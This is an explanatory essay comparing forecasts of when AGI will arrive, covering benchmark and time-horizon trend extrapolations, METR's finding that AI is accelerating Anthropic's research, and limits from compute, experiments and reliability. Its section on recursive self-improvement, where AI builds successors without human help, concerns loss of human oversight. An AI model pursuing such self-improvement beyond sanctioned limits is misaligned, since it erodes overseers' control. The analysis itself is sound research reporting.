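People who think AGI has yet to arrive disagree widely about when it will. In September 2026, Shane Legg, who suggested the term and later co-founded Google DeepMind, was "comfortable" with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, though he thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that he raised the figure to 65% amid a run of AI-assisted scientific results in late November. "By 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, which is about 13 or 25 months from late November 2026.

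Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, has repeatedly brought his date forward. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested around 2030. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) reports that he has since shortened this to two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. He uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

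Larger groups of forecasters mostly give later dates. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The standard in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is that a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, includes results from an older survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two events.

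The table also includes *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress. It describes the course its authors considered most likely when they wrote it. Their median date was later than the scenario's because they also gave some weight to much slower progress.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, 2025 | Rapid takeoff of AGI | 2027 | Most likely course |
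| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal" AGI | By 2028 | 65% chance |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 | Personal estimate |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047 | Median, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
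| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | Median, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | Median |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Median |

The institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or roughly 40%, and the year in which it reaches 50% would be later.

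### How much of the spread comes from the target

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gives the clearest evidence that the choice of event matters, because it asked about two events. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect full automation of labour until 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra time needed to put AI to use in the economy, but part of it probably comes from how respondents interpreted the questions, because 69 years is a long time to deploy a machine that already outperforms people at everything. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the event is the same.

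On Metaculus, the forecast for the harder question is only four years later than the forecast for the easier one. The forecasts for the easier question and from the institute's experts are about 22 years apart, but that gap can't all be attributed to the definition because both the event and the forecasters differ. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

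The most relevant forecasts for someone who hopes that AGI will be reliable are those that define it by professional standards. A lawyer at the 90th percentile seldom cites invented cases, so a system that outperformed her would have to avoid them too. Full automation of labour is at least as demanding, because it leaves nobody to check the work. Hassabis's definition and Legg's "minimal" AGI set no comparable standard for error rates. A system could fulfil Legg's forecast in 2028 and still need supervision in a hospital or a law firm, so his date and the experts' 2050 could both be right.

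### How earlier forecasts have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
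| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

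Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, though a mathematician steered that work. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

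Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. At that pace, an event predicted for 30 months after publication would happen after 33 to 43 months.

Bold predictions about work have often set dates that were too early. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it was tracking. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents, each by a date that has passed. The predictions were selected for being the "loudest", so the one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

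Three of the four failed predictions were about AI doing people's jobs, while many of the forecasts that underestimated progress were about test scores. This fits the slower progress in reliability, since jobs require dependable work, while a system can often do well on a test with a success rate well below 100%. Revenue and the use of AI at work are exceptions, because they also grew faster than forecasters expected, though both can grow while people continue to check the results.

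None of this directly tests a forecast of AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are well calibrated, and little independent checking of its most influential models. But they find that estimates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In the researcher survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have justified a large revision, but a 13-year change in one year also suggests that the researchers had little firm basis for either date. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who use them follow the same benchmarks and read one another's forecasts.

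Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible arrival dates for AGI, including early ones. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and the researchers had to correct citations to papers that did not exist. Many people expect AGI to end this kind of unreliability.

### Extending a trend

One way to get from present data to a date is to measure progress, assume that it continues and calculate when it reaches a chosen level. A single benchmark is a poor guide because scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off near the maximum. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and relates them to the expected score by

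score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the results together puts old and new models on one scale, even if they never took the same test.

On this scale, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%, although the second is five times as large in percentage points. Todd says his forecasts were too slow partly because he did not fully appreciate this in early 2025.

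Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, and it puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level in November, according to Mowshowitz. The trend is fairly steady, but it can't be used to date AGI without first deciding which score counts as AGI. At 14 points a year from 167, a threshold of 180 would be 11 months away and a threshold of 220 nearly four years away, but nobody has shown that either score corresponds to human-level ability.

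Time horizons use a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. METR's last estimate before it introduced new tasks was a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, agents would complete half of month-long tasks by mid-2027.

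Higher reliability would take longer to reach. If the 80% horizon remains a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in spring 2028. They would reach 99% success in about autumn 2029 if they fail at a constant rate throughout a task, or in early 2031 if their failure rate falls in the way Hamilton estimated for some leading models. All these dates depend on an estimate at the edge of what METR could measure and on tasks mostly from software, where progress has been fastest.

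Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 to using METR's chart to predict when AGI will arrive. It defined AGI as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. It pointed out that by 2018 language models could already beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Models have become far more useful since then, but the objection still applies to any forecast that treats success on a set of tasks as the ability to do a job.

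### AI that speeds up AI research

The other way to estimate a date is to assume that the trend will steepen as AI does more of the work of improving AI. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its successor without human help, and that successor designs the next. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

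The best outside evidence comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

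Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower than a doubling. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and at 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. A sustained doubling is therefore close to the best available estimate for one company, but METR's range also includes a much smaller speed-up.

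Other explanations are possible. METR itself warned that the index measures easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate progress, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, so part of Anthropic's acceleration could be catching up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he acknowledges that, based on released models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, though he thinks the acceleration is real.

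Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

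Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less, because the slowest steps limit the pace of research. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, which is an overall speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

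OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports uneven gains. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, they believed that agents made each person at least 1.67 times as productive, since 60% of the team with agents would have to match the full team without them.

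GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has publicly released with a rating of "High" for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level. OpenAI's tests included finding the causes of failed experiments, writing faster code for its chips and shortening the training of a small language model. They show that Astra can do parts of a researcher's job, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI as a whole is progressing. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's capabilities index had too few data points to tell whether Astra was above the trend.

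How much sooner AGI would arrive depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace. A constant doubling of that pace would cut the wait to five years, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would cut it to between 7.7 and 3.3 years. If the pace instead doubled every year, starting at twice the old rate, AGI would take two and a half years. Sam Altman told an audience on 1 December that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, but he gave no date for AGI.

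### Reasons for delay

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had no confidence in this finding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) names two possible limits: tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and computing power may become scarcer as other bottlenecks disappear.

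Computing power has grown quickly enough to make this a serious possibility. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At four times a year, a training run would need 64 times as much compute after three years. Even if chips became twice as energy-efficient in that time, a run of the same length would draw 32 times as much power. Developers would have to build the power supply and data centres, find more efficient methods, or accept slower growth.

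Experiments in the physical world take time that AI cannot always shorten. Inc. Russia says this limits research in physics, chemistry and biology, and adds that scientists already have more AI-generated results to check and interpret. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes that long even if AI designed it. Slow experiments would delay the benefits of AGI more than AGI itself, because most AI research takes place on computers. But they would also delay AGI under definitions that require robots or scientific discoveries, since robots need physical practice and many discoveries need experiments.

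Adoption may be slower still, because companies have to reorganise work, connect old software and decide who is responsible for errors. Any forecast of when AI will do most work has to account for these steps, though they don't affect whether it is capable of that work. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

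Developers could also slow down on purpose. Pachocki wants AI development to move only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, with a coordinated slowdown when necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, The Indian Express reports. These calls have had little visible effect on the overall pace so far, and METR found Anthropic's progress accelerating in the same months. None of the trend calculations account for a lasting agreement among the leading developers, which could change a forecast for 2028, though a pause of a few weeks at one company would hardly affect it.

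Reliability may be the last obstacle to replacing workers. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be autonomous as well as capable, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* emphasises. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%, and the average time per task fell from 75 minutes to about 40. The failure rate fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. If each release cut failures by a fifth, it would take about 15 more releases to bring them down to 1%.

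That projection could easily be too slow, because scores often jump in the middle of an S-curve. It could also be too optimistic, because faulty or ambiguous questions can make the last few points on a benchmark unreachable. Hassabis lists consistency, along with memory and continual learning, among the problems researchers still have to solve before AGI. Until researchers solve them, employers can use AI widely but will need people to check its work.
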